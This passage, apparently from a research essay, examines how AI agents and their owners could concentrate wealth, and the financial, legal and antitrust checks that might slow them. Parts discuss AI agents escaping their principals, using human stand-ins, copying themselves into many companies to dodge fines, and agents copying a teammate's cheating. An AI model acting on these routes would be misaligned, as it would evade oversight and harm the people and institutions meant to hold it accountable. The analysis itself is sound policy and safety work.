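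Some people earn higher returns than others year after year. In *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020) used tax records covering everyone in Norway from 2005 to 2015. The average return after inflation was 3.8 per cent a year. They separated each person's lasting tendency to do better or worse from luck, age and the types of asset held. This tendency had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so someone two standard deviations above average would earn about 10 points a year more than average, an edge close to 0.1.

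Skill seems to be part of the explanation. Fagereng and colleagues found lasting differences in people's returns even on insured bank deposits, which are risk-free, and the differences were largest for private businesses. However, 11 years is far short of the 154 that such an edge would need. Children of people with high returns also tended to earn high returns, but less so at the very top.

### Other ways wealth becomes concentrated

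Wealth can become concentrated even if nobody has an edge. In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a company's percentage growth in a given year is random and does not depend on its size. Suppose many equally skilled people start with the same wealth, and each person's wealth typically moves up or down by about 20 per cent a year at random. After 50 years the richest 1 per cent would own about 18 per cent of all the wealth, and after 100 years about 37 per cent, through luck alone.

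Relying on random growth is a poor plan for any particular actor, since nobody can choose to be lucky. An owner who runs thousands of unrelated firms would have some lucky ones, but the firms together would grow at close to the average rate. To gain on everyone else, the owner must pick better firms, run them better or pay less for them.

Under preferential attachment, newcomers tend to join whatever is already popular, as when diners choose the busier restaurant, so early luck has a longer effect. If each new customer picks a firm with a probability proportional to its existing customers, two firms that start with one customer each could end up with almost any split of the market. A firm that has ten customers when its only rival has one will finish with 91 per cent of the market on average. If both have 100 customers, each will very probably stay near half. So an agent that finds its first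 customers a week before its rivals may gain far more from that week than from any later week.

*Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a summary from University College London, describes four experiments in which van de Rijt and colleagues gave some people a success at random and measured whether more followed. The researchers chose 200 new, unfunded Kickstarter projects and donated to half of them. Of the projects they funded, 70 per cent then attracted money from someone else, compared with 39 per cent of the others. On Epinions, a site for product reviews, 90 per cent of the reviews they endorsed earned a "very helpful" rating within two weeks, compared with 77 per cent of the rest. Giving productive Wikipedia editors an award raised the share who later received another from 31 to 40 per cent.

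In the fourth experiment, giving petitions a dozen signatures raised the share that gained at least one more from 52 to 66 per cent. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues later described the experiment's effect on the rate of signing as statistically insignificant. When they repeated the experiment with 400 more similar petitions, signing rose steadily with the number of signatures they had given.

An actor with many projects could use this effect cheaply by giving each a small push. But in the 2014 experiments a bigger push helped little, and doubling the donation did not double a project's success. An early gift therefore seems better at getting a project noticed than at making it dominate its rivals.

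Economies of scale can create a more durable lead because the larger producer has lower costs per customer. If developing a product costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs another $1, a firm with 10 million customers spends $101 on each, and one with 100 million spends $11. The larger firm can charge less and still earn more, so *δ* rises as the firm grows. AI models have this kind of upfront cost because developers pay to train each one only once. Wealthy people may also benefit from scale. In Norway, average returns rose with wealth and rose fastest at the very top, though riskier investments explain part of that.

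### Better judgement in a market

Economists have long argued that money flows to investors with accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, show how this works in a simple economy where people bet on the next event. Suppose that an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening each round. Ann knows this, Bob thinks the chance is 50 per cent, and each divides their money between the two outcomes in proportion to their beliefs. If the event happens, the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. If it doesn't, the ratio shrinks by a factor of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore rises on average by

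0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.02 per round.

This has the same form as the share formula, with *δ* equal to 0.02 times the number of rounds in a year. If Ann starts with 1 per cent of their combined wealth, she typically needs about 228 rounds to reach half. That would take longer than any human life at one round a year, but less than four and a half years at one a week. So speed can turn slightly better judgement into a large yearly advantage, if there are enough separate bets and enough people like Bob to take the other side.

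In this model, patience can matter as much as accuracy. If Ann reinvests 97 per cent of her wealth each round and Bob reinvests 99 per cent, Bob slowly gets ahead, because his higher saving slightly more than offsets her better judgement. An AI agent has no household to support and no heirs to divide a fortune among, so its principal could reinvest nearly everything.

Families rarely leave invested money to compound for long. According to a foreword published by the CFA Institute Research Foundation, a dollar invested in American shares in 1871 would have grown to more than $20,000 by 2025, after inflation, yet nobody seems to have inherited such a fortune. A family that had invested $100,000 would now have over $2 billion, without any edge over other investors, but only if it had spent none of the money for more than 150 years.

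In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley prove that the result about accurate investors can fail if markets are incomplete, meaning that people cannot trade on every possible event. Real markets are incomplete. Someone who correctly expects a town to prosper in 20 years may find nothing to buy that would pay off only if that happens.

### How an edge can bankrupt its owner

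Ann's success also depends on the size of her bets. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler with an edge should stake. Suppose that the gambler stakes a fraction *f* of their wealth each round at even odds and wins with probability *p*. The logarithm of their wealth grows on average by

*p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

per round, which is highest at *f* = 2*p* − 1. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, the best stake is 20 per cent.

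| Share of wealth staked each round | Typical wealth after 100 rounds, starting from $100 |
|---|---|
| 10% | $450 |
| 20% | $750 |
| 30% | $440 |
| 40% | $78 |
| 50% | $3 |

All these gamblers win 60 of their 100 bets, but those who stake 40 per cent or more of their money on each bet lose money. A gambler who starts with $100 and stakes half each time has $75 after one win and one loss. The *average* wealth of those who stake half would still be enormous, because a tiny number win far more than 60 times. An agent told to maximise expected profit might therefore choose a stake that would almost certainly ruin its principal.

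Overconfidence has the same effect. A gambler who mistakes a 60 per cent chance for 70 per cent will stake 40 per cent of his money and slowly lose money despite having an edge. Many copies can also place one huge bet without noticing. If 50 copies each invest 1 per cent of their owner's money in unrelated businesses, the risk is moderate, but if they all make the same mistake about the same market, they have in effect staked half the money on one bet.

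### Strategies that fill up

A gambler's even odds stay the same however rich he becomes, but most real opportunities have a capacity limit, an amount of capital or effort beyond which they no longer earn their usual return. Suppose a fund's strategy beats the market by 10 percentage points a year when almost no money is invested in it, and by one point less for each billion dollars added. With $1 billion, it earns an extra $90 million a year. With $5 billion, it earns an extra $250 million, which is the maximum. With $10 billion, it only matches the market.

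*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) uses this idea to explain why mutual funds that beat the market rarely keep doing so. Investors notice that a manager is skilled and give the fund more money, until it is so large that it no longer beats the market. The manager is still skilled and earns more in fees because the fund is larger. Past returns are therefore a poor guide to future ones, even though managers differ in ability.

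Later research by Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz suggests that growth does hurt a fund's returns, but generally less than Berk and Green had assumed and too little to explain why good performance fades so quickly. To isolate the effect of size, they used ratings from the research company Morningstar, because a small difference in returns can change a fund's rating, which then brings in or drives away a lot of money. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green's model also mishandles funds above or below their best size.

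Medallion, a hedge fund run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, shows how tightly capacity can limit even an exceptional advantage. According to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*, it earned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years. An investment of $100 million growing at a steady 66 per cent a year would have become about $670 trillion over those 31 years, more than all the personal wealth in the world.

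Instead, the firm has kept the fund small. Harvard's *Renaissance Technologies* explains that the firm held Medallion to between $9 billion and $10 billion so that its own trades would not move prices too much, and let only employees and their families invest. The newsletter Quant Enthusiasts (2026) reports that the fund pays out its profits to these investors every year. A return of 66 per cent on $10 billion is $6.6 billion. Even if no one else's wealth grew, someone who saved that much every year would need more than 750 years to accumulate 1 per cent of the world's wealth.

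Renaissance also had larger funds, open to outside investors, but could not earn as much with them. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) gives 2016 returns, after fees, of 21.5 per cent and 10.7 per cent for two of these funds and 25 per cent for Medallion, which charged higher fees and was having a relatively slow year.

An owner of AI agents could respond by looking for many more strategies, each with its own limit. If copies of the agents found 100 strategies as good as Medallion's, they would earn $660 billion a year. But the strategies would have to be separate, because those that buy the same shares or serve the same customers run into the same limit. Even a whole field can be small; for example, all the world's races in high-frequency share trading are worth about $5 billion a year. Growth beyond the limits of trading would have to come from making and selling things,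 which is slower and needs workers, buildings and customers.

### Rivals who catch up

Even a strategy with plenty of room to grow stops giving an edge once others copy it. For AI agents, one useful measure of how soon that happens is the gap between closed models, which only their developer can run, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared their scores on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a public closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

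The length of the lag depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, while Barry found a longer one in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers cannot train on secret questions, so the longer gap may be closer to what a business would notice.

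An edge of *δ* that lasts *T* years multiplies its owner's wealth, relative to everyone else's, by *e*^(*δT*).

| How long the edge lasts | *δ* = 0.1 | *δ* = 0.5 | *δ* = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.03 times | 1.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.05 times | 1.3 times | 3.2 times |
| 10 months | 1.1 times | 1.5 times | 6.8 times |
| 2 years | 1.2 times | 2.7 times | 99 times |

An actor that starts with $100 million and grows its wealth ten times as fast as the rest of the world becomes only 1.8 times richer relative to everyone else during a three-month lead. To own half the world's wealth, it would have to keep that lead more than 25 times as long.

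However, a developer that keeps releasing better models can always be three months ahead. The effect of that lead depends on how much difference three months of progress makes. If a year's improvement in models adds 0.4 to the growth rate of a business that uses them, a permanent three-month lead gives an edge of 0.1, and reaching half takes 154 years again. If a year's improvement adds 2, the edge is 0.5 and reaching half takes 31 years. Such a lead is therefore dangerous only if the same developer stays in front, and most dangerous when AI is improving very quickly.

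A rival that downloads a model doesn't get its users' trust, their contracts or the chips it runs on. A company that uses a three-month lead to sign ten-year contracts keeps some of the benefit after its rivals have an equally good model. Customers can limit this advantage by refusing long contracts or choosing a cheaper supplier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model trailed the leading closed model by three points on a capability index and cost 60 per cent as much. Such competition gives users, rather than developers, much of the benefit of better models.

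### Taxes and losses

Taxes slow compounding in two ways. If everybody pays 30 per cent of their gains, an edge of 0.1 falls to about 0.07, and the time needed to reach a half share grows from 154 to 220 years. A yearly tax of 2 per cent on very large fortunes lowers only their owners' growth rates, by about 0.02, which lengthens the time from 154 to about 193 years. In Norway, people at the 90th percentile of wealth earned annual returns about 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th before tax, and 10 points higher after it. Part of the pre-tax gap came from poorer people paying interest on debts. For an actor with an edge of 2.3, ordinary taxes would make little difference.

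Fast growth also makes it easier to recover from a loss. An actor that loses 90 per cent of its wealth needs 2.3/*δ* years to regain its position, which is 23 years at an edge of 0.1 and one year at 2.3. No edge helps after a total loss. If an actor has a 2 per cent chance each year of going bankrupt or having a court seize its property, it has about a 4 per cent chance of surviving the 154 years it needs at an edge of 0.1, and an 87 per cent chance of surviving the seven years it needs at 2.3. Slow compounding therefore depends on avoiding disaster for a very long time, which very few companies or families have done.

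### What a compounding story has to assume

The story is most plausible if the actor starts rich and has an edge that others can't copy. An actor with $1 trillion and an edge of 2.3 would own half the world's wealth in 2.7 years rather than 6.7. But it would have to add about $9 trillion in the first year, when the world's output is only somewhat above $100 trillion a year. Buying companies at a fair price would not achieve this, since it only exchanges one asset for another. The actor would have to produce an enormous amount of new wealth or get other people's wealth for much less than it is worth. It would also need other rich actors not to use similar agents.

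A developer with private models could have a longer lead than public comparisons indicate. Raschka measured only public models and noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If a company uses a new model internally for six months before releasing it, and an open-weight rival appears three months after the release, its real lead is nine months. At an edge of 2.3, the company would grow by a factor of 5.6 relative to everyone else over those nine months, compared with 1.8 over the three months after release. Over a two-year lead, the factor would be about 99.

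A company that keeps a model secret gives up the money that customers would have paid to use it. It would have to earn more than that from its own businesses, trades or research projects, where it could meet the same capacity limits as Medallion. Other leading developers may also have private models of similar strength. Outsiders cannot measure such a lead directly and might notice only that one company's profits were growing unusually fast.

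By then there might be little time to respond. At an edge of 2.3, an actor starting with $500 billion, or 0.1 per cent of the world's wealth, would need three years to own half of it. It would need 14 years at an edge of 0.5 and 69 years at 0.1.

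## Legal and bank identity: who can own what an AI agent earns

Wealth can compound for years only if somebody owns it and can defend it in court. An AI agent cannot be that owner because it is not a legal person, which is a human or an entity such as a company that can legally own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that no AI system has this status yet, and that the law traces an AI's actions to a legal person, and in the end to a human. An agent that earns money therefore needs to use the name of a legal person at almost every step towards keeping and investing it.

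### Where the law requires a person

Suppose an agent has sold a few hundred reports online and needs a bank account for the proceeds. Know-your-customer rules require US banks and other financial firms to verify who their customers are. A bank must collect a human customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and then check them, for example against a passport.

A company can open an account too, but it must prove that it exists. Under a rule in force since 2018, the bank must also generally identify every human who owns at least a quarter of the company, and one human with significant responsibility for running it. If a company has five equal owners, the bank doesn't have to identify any of them as owners, because each holds only a fifth. The company must still name a human for the management role, which an agent cannot fill even if it makes every decision.

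Forming the company is easier. Delaware has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Many are limited liability companies (LLCs), whose owners normally risk only what they put in. To create one, a founder files a short certificate that gives the company's name and the details of a registered agent, a local representative who accepts legal papers. The certificate does not list the owners, though the company must give its registered agent the name of a human contact.

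Delaware is stricter with corporations, the form most large firms use, and requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human. An LLC needs no directors, and another company can manage it.

Every British company must have at least one human director. Since November 2025, new directors have had to prove their identity to Companies House, the national register, and existing directors had a year to do the same. The requirement also covers people who control a company, for instance by holding more than a quarter of its shares. Before then, Companies House did not verify the names it received, and some people registered companies under invented names.

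The United States nearly had a similar register. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring most companies to report their beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control them, to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office. Reporting began in 2024, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company created in the United States, well over 99 per cent of those covered. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that the exemption still applied in January 2026. So although an American company's bank usually knows who owns the company, no federal register brings this information together.

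Later steps in building a business also involve people, as these US examples show.

| Step | Who can take it | Where a human comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a lease | Any person or company | Landlords often want a new company's owner to guarantee the rent |
| Employing staff | Any person or company | Someone must inspect each new employee's documents and sign a form under penalty of perjury |
| Paying tax | Any person or company | A company must name a human who controls it to get a tax number |
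| Holding a licence | Depends on the trade | A brokerage generally needs at least two managers who have passed exams |

The tax number affects most of the other steps, because a company usually needs one to open an account or pay staff. If a company deducts tax from wages and keeps it, the tax authority can collect the full amount from the people who knowingly let that happen.

Most of these steps take a human a few minutes or hours, so they barely slow a business down. They also don't limit how many companies one person may own, so someone could lawfully sign the forms for a thousand agent-run firms, though that would be a lot of paperwork.

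### Money without a name

Cryptocurrency is the main exception. Any computer can instantly create a wallet, and anyone who has the wallet's secret key can spend the money in it. An agent can therefore receive and spend cryptocurrency without identifying anybody. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media, though its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet.

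An agent that holds the key to a wallet doesn't legally own the money in it. If a thief empties the wallet, the agent can't sue. If the agent works for somebody, a court would probably treat the coins as that person's property. Nobody has settled who owns the earnings of an agent that has escaped its principal, but the agent would have no right to object if a government seized them.

Identity checks also apply again when the money leaves the wallet. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into dollars must verify their customers. Companies that issue stablecoins, tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar, can freeze them. A 2025 US law requires American issuers to be able to do this when lawfully ordered to. Ownership records for land and company shares list legal persons.

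*Governance Risks in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for DAOs, groups that vote with digital tokens and carry out decisions through programs on a blockchain. Even if anyone can inspect a DAO's transactions, a regulated financial institution needs a counterparty it can identify and hold to an agreement. So an agent with a wallet might pay for computing and odd jobs for a long time, but would struggle to borrow from a bank or buy a factory.

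Operating without a company can also be financially risky for the people involved. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) cites a 2023 case in which a federal court in California found that a DAO could count as a general partnership, which would make its partners personally responsible for its debts.

### Who gets the profit and who pays for the harm

When an agent works for a human owner, its earnings legally belong to the owner or the owner's company. The agent may choose the stock and hire the staff, as at Andon Market, but it has no right to a share of the profit, and the owner can replace it and keep the business. By default, the US tax authority treats the profit of an LLC with one human member as that member's own income.

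The need for a legal and bank identity seriously limits an agent that pursues its own aims, but it doesn't stop an owner who uses agents to become powerful. Someone with 10,000 profitable agents has as much right to the proceeds as someone with 10,000 profitable employees, and the bank's checks only confirm who that person is. Company law even helps the owner by protecting their gains from rivals and letting the company outlive its founder.

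Identity rules also have little effect on an owner who follows an agent's advice. Suppose the owner of a chain of shops asks an agent each morning what to do and approves every recommendation. The records then show a human making all the decisions. The owner can refuse, but may have stopped examining the reasons years ago, especially if earlier refusals lost money. A bank can't easily detect this, and taking advice is legal. The agent's influence still depends on the owner's continued trust.

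It is less clear who is responsible for the harm an AI agent causes than who owns the profit it earns. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who staffs a new company with AI agents, one of which researches the market by scraping websites and collecting whatever corporate material it can find. If a human employee broke the law this way, the victim could sue the employee and perhaps the employer. The victim can't sue an agent, because it isn't a legal person. It may also be hard to hold the founder responsible for something the agent decided to do on its own, even though the founder automatically receives the profit.

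Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm on its own (Markovic, 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*). Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else caused it.

AB 316 helps only if the victim can find a defendant. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* discusses agents for which a defendant may be hard to find. One person may have created the model, and another may have retrained it or merged it with a third person's model. Anyone can run OpenClaw bots, which are open-source agents, on their own machine with any model.

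### Whether software can already run a company

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in the mid-2010s that software could direct a company under existing American law. LLC statutes leave most internal rules to the operating agreement, a contract among the members, which can commit the company to do whatever a program decides. If the human members then left, Bayern argued, the company might continue without any. The software would control a legal person and could use it to own property and make contracts, though it would still not be a legal person itself.

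Many statutes dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern thought a carefully written agreement could deal with this. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied in 2018 that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would be unlikely to accept the result.

The entrepreneur John Nay later took a position close to Bayern's. In a 2023 essay in *Science*, recalled in Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), he and a co-author argued that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. By contrast, Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, treats the capacity to be a legal person as a precondition for an AI to serve as a manager. Rhee suggests that owners should require an AI manager by contract to act loyally and carefully, and that the owners should reserve some decisions for themselves and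 keep the power to remove it.

This dispute matters less in practice than it seems to. Even if Bayern is right and a company without any humans can exist in law, it could be unable to open an American bank account, because it would have nobody to name when the bank asked who was responsible for running it.

### A-corps and the problem of counting agents

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would rather give AI-run companies a legal form of their own. Their starting point is that it can be very hard to establish which AI agent did something wrong. They imagine someone who lets a Claude agent speed up their home internet. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which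 one authorised the connection or on whose behalf.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need. One of them, thin identity, ties every action by an AI to a human principal, much as know-your-customer rules tie a payment to a customer. This lets a victim or a prosecutor find the human who might be responsible.

Thick identity separates the agents themselves into lasting units, each with its own stable and coherent goals. The number of agents depends on their goals rather than on the hardware or the model's name. If 17 copies pursue one set of goals together, they may count as a single agent, but two copies with competing goals count as two.

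The case for thick identity is that punishing humans is sometimes not enough. Arbel and colleagues compare an agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder. If the law could punish only Walmart, it would have little influence on employees, because managers cannot foresee or watch everything employees do. The owner of an AI agent may have been careful, or may be abroad, bankrupt or dead. A penalty that takes away something the agent needs for its goals could still deter it. Arbel and colleagues say the agent need not be conscious for this to work, as long as it responds to incentives.

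The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and it would have to disclose its owners. An AI could act for the company only by presenting the company's digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could pass on narrower permissions, such as the right to spend up to $500 on supplies. Every valid act could then be traced to a named owner, which would provide thin identity.

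Thick identity is supposed to develop on its own. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, which the A-corp would own. The managing AI would have a reason to choose and audit its subordinates carefully, because agents with other goals could spend those resources on their own projects if it gave them broad permissions. A-corps that did this badly would run out of money. Those that survived should behave like single agents with coherent goals, and should avoid breaking the law because they would have to pay damages.

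This prediction comes from economic reasoning, and the experiments on agent teams give some reason to doubt it. Many agents copied a teammate's cheating, some of them after a reviewer had rejected it. A managing AI may therefore struggle to control its subordinates, even with good incentives.

The same process would favour A-corps that are good at accumulating wealth. Arbel and colleagues see an agent's need for resources as a way for the law to influence it. The law has the most influence over a company that has something to lose but is not rich enough to ignore a fine. Human owners would remain a check on a rich A-corp if they were willing to take money out of it or close it.

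Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough firms to adopt the form voluntarily. They propose legal mandates and suggest that governments could enforce them by controlling access to US markets and computing power.

### Companies that copy themselves

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, want to prevent companies that no human controls. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would lack the kind of consciousness that justifies human-like rights. But a company doesn't need to be conscious to have rights, so AIs could gain many legal powers by running companies, even if no one settles the question of AI consciousness. Hoel and Aguirre fear that AIs would use each right they gain to obtain others.

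Companies can already do more than own property and make contracts. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that the US Supreme Court affirmed in 2010 that freedom of speech covers corporations, and in 2014 that privately held ones can exercise religion. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, points out that companies can spend money to influence elections, so an AI that ran a company could too.

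Hoel and Aguirre's most relevant argument is about punishment. In a scenario that Markovic summarises, thousands of machine corporations register in the Marshall Islands, which already recognises DAOs, and do business in the United States or the European Union. When regulators pursue one, the group goes to court and moves assets to existing or newly formed sister companies. No human runs these companies, so there is nobody to imprison, and the worst penalties are fines and dissolution.

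A simple calculation shows why both the missing prison sentence and the copying matter. Let *B* be the profit from breaking a rule, *q* the chance of getting caught and *F* the fine. A company that cares only about money gains by breaking the rule if

*B* > *qF*.

If a company can make $1 million by breaking a rule, but has a 20 per cent chance of being caught and fined $10 million, the expected fine is $2 million and breaking the rule loses money on average. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If it holds only $3 million, including the illegal profit, its expected loss is $600,000 and breaking the rule is profitable on average. A group can therefore weaken fines by dividing its wealth among many small companies. A human manager would also have to consider the risk of prison, which doesn't shrink when the company has less money.

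Human owners already use companies to avoid liability, and courts sometimes respond by "piercing the corporate veil", which makes the owners pay. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that giving AIs legal personality would make this problem worse, because people could hide behind "synthetic fronts". It adds that AI can take part in commerce without a new kind of legal person.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI-run companies are less of a concern because governments can dissolve the corporations they create. But *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes the law professor Lynn LoPucki's warning that someone can form a company in some places within an hour for as little as $70. If copies of an algorithm run companies in three jurisdictions, a court order against one does not affect the others. LoPucki favoured banning businesses run by algorithms, which he expected to be useful mostly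 for crime.

At $70 each, 10,000 new companies would cost $700,000, which a rich owner could easily afford. But a new company has no bank account, licence or record of paying its suppliers. Copying is therefore a much bigger danger where companies can operate on cryptocurrency or find banks that make few checks. Hoel and Aguirre suggest that the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, could use this bottleneck by updating its standards to cut machine corporations off from banks.

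Markovic reports proposals to make each company name at least one person who actually controls it and is accountable for its actions. The proposals would also create a national register linking each AI agent to a human supervisor, and bar developers from building AI systems whose reasoning people cannot read.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that giving AIs some rights would make people safer. In their view, an AI that cannot own anything has little to lose from a conflict with humans. If AIs could hold property, make contracts and sue over harm, both sides could benefit from a long series of small trades, which a conflict would end.

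If an AI earns $1 million a year by trading and values each year's income at 95 per cent of the previous year's, continued peace is worth $20 million to it. It therefore gains from a conflict only if it expects to win more than that. This argument is less reassuring about an AI with a realistic chance of extreme power than about one that could steal a few million dollars. The same rights would also let AIs accumulate wealth lawfully, which might eventually leave humans with less influence.

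### Draft laws in Delaware and Argentina

Delaware may become the first state to recognise AI agents as company managers. In July 2026 its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, notes a conflict of interest, because Patibanda-Sanchez would run the scheme and Nay's firm is building it.

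According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), the draft bill would allow AICs for a 30-month trial under state supervision. An agent would make business decisions without routine human oversight, and the company could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. Each AIC would have a single member, who must keep it adequately funded.

The member would generally not be liable for what the AIC does, except in cases of fraud, wilful lawbreaking, or activities outside the company's stated purpose that the member knew or should have known about. Supporters argue that the new form would make agents' actions traceable and give victims somebody to sue. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the protection for members seemed too generous.

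The draft's funding rule addresses the problem of companies too poor to pay their fines, if "adequately" means enough to cover the harm an agent might do. But the member can itself be a company, so investigators may have to trace ownership through more companies to find a human. According to Quinn, the draft would keep many of the records AICs give to state regulators outside Delaware's freedom of information law, so the public would have trouble checking.

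On 26 October 2026, James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Markovic reports that the draft has cleared a legislative subcommittee, but as of 19 November nobody had introduced it in the state's General Assembly. TechSpot expected that to happen in 2027.

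Argentina's President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill in May 2026 that would create a "non-human corporation". He wrote in the Financial Times that such a company could have human shareholders but would not need any, though it would have to disclose its ultimate beneficial owners. He considers limited liability a precondition for businesses whose AI systems make unpredictable decisions.

*Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Argentine bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. The promoter could lose personal savings over the company's debts, while the member of a Delaware AIC usually would not. In December, Markovic still described the Argentine plan as a proposal.

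Other American states explicitly prohibit AI personhood. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four, and Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have such laws. These laws keep an AI system from becoming a legal person, but Markovic points out that they do little against a machine corporation, which would be an ordinary company that follows a program's decisions.

### People who lend their names

A rule that requires a human owner or director works only if that human has real control. The human may be a stand-in, someone whose name appears in the records while somebody else decides. Stand-ins are much older than AI, and some of these arrangements are legal if the people involved disclose who is in charge.

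The checks meant to expose hidden owners have often been weak. In an experiment published in 2012, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed about 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. In almost half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it did not ask for any. Many countries have tightened their rules since then.

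Better identity checks cannot fully solve this problem. Britain's new system can confirm a director's identity, but not that the director makes the decisions. Markovic says Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human.

*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes testing for control as well as identity. A machine's record would list the humans who control it. A machine that sets its own goals could act only if someone could control it in real time or recover from what it did. A bank could apply this by occasionally asking the named human to halt the company's payments. A stand-in who merely signs forms would probably fail this test, but one who had the password and followed an agent's instructions might pass.

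Stand-ins would still be an unreliable way for an agent with its own ambitions to hold a fortune. The stand-in legally owns the company and can sell it, empty its account or go to the police, and the agent has no standing to sue. Someone paid $2,000 a month to lend their name to a company would need about two years to earn what they could take at once if it had $50,000 in the bank, and more than 2,000 years if it had $50 million. Spreading the money among many stand-ins would reduce each one's temptation but make it more likely that somebody talks.

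A principal who is willing to own everything openly has none of these problems. They could own 10,000 agent-run firms, pass every identity check and keep all the profit.

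## Antitrust, disclosure rules and political backlash

Openly owning 10,000 profitable firms breaks no law in itself, but competition authorities can still sue an owner that large, disclosure rules can make the owner's dealings public, and voters can demand new limits. These checks take from days to decades, and a fast-growing business may become harder to stop in the meantime.

### Monopoly cases

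Under the Sherman Act of 1890, a US antitrust law, a company is guilty of monopolisation if it has monopoly power in a market and gained or kept it improperly, for instance by shutting out rivals. Winning nearly every customer with a better product is legal. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the states and injured companies can all sue, and a court can order the company to change its conduct or sell parts of itself.

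Courts rarely find monopoly power when a company has less than half of its market, and they look at one market at a time. An owner with 5 per cent of each of a thousand markets would therefore have no monopoly, however rich they became. An owner who runs copies of an agent in every industry might end up in this position.

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in 1870, and within about ten years it controlled some 90 per cent of American oil refining. The federal government sued in 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered the company's break-up in 1911. Most of the delay came before the lawsuit, partly because Congress did not pass a federal antitrust law until 1890. The owners kept their wealth after the break-up because they received shares in all 34 successor companies, and Rockefeller became richer as the share prices rose.

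| Case | Lawsuit | Ruling on whether the company broke the law | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1906 | 1909: yes | Broken up in 1911 |
| Google, search | October 2020 | August 2024: yes | No break-up; both sides have appealed |
| Google, advertising tools | January 2023 | April 2025: yes | No break-up |
| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025: no | FTC has appealed |

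In the search case, the remedies the judge ordered in September 2025 let Google keep paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. Apple earned an estimated $20 billion from this arrangement in 2022. Vaheesan (2026) complains in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that two judges found Google guilty and then left it able to break the law again. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases. The states make a similar argument in their appeal, saying Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

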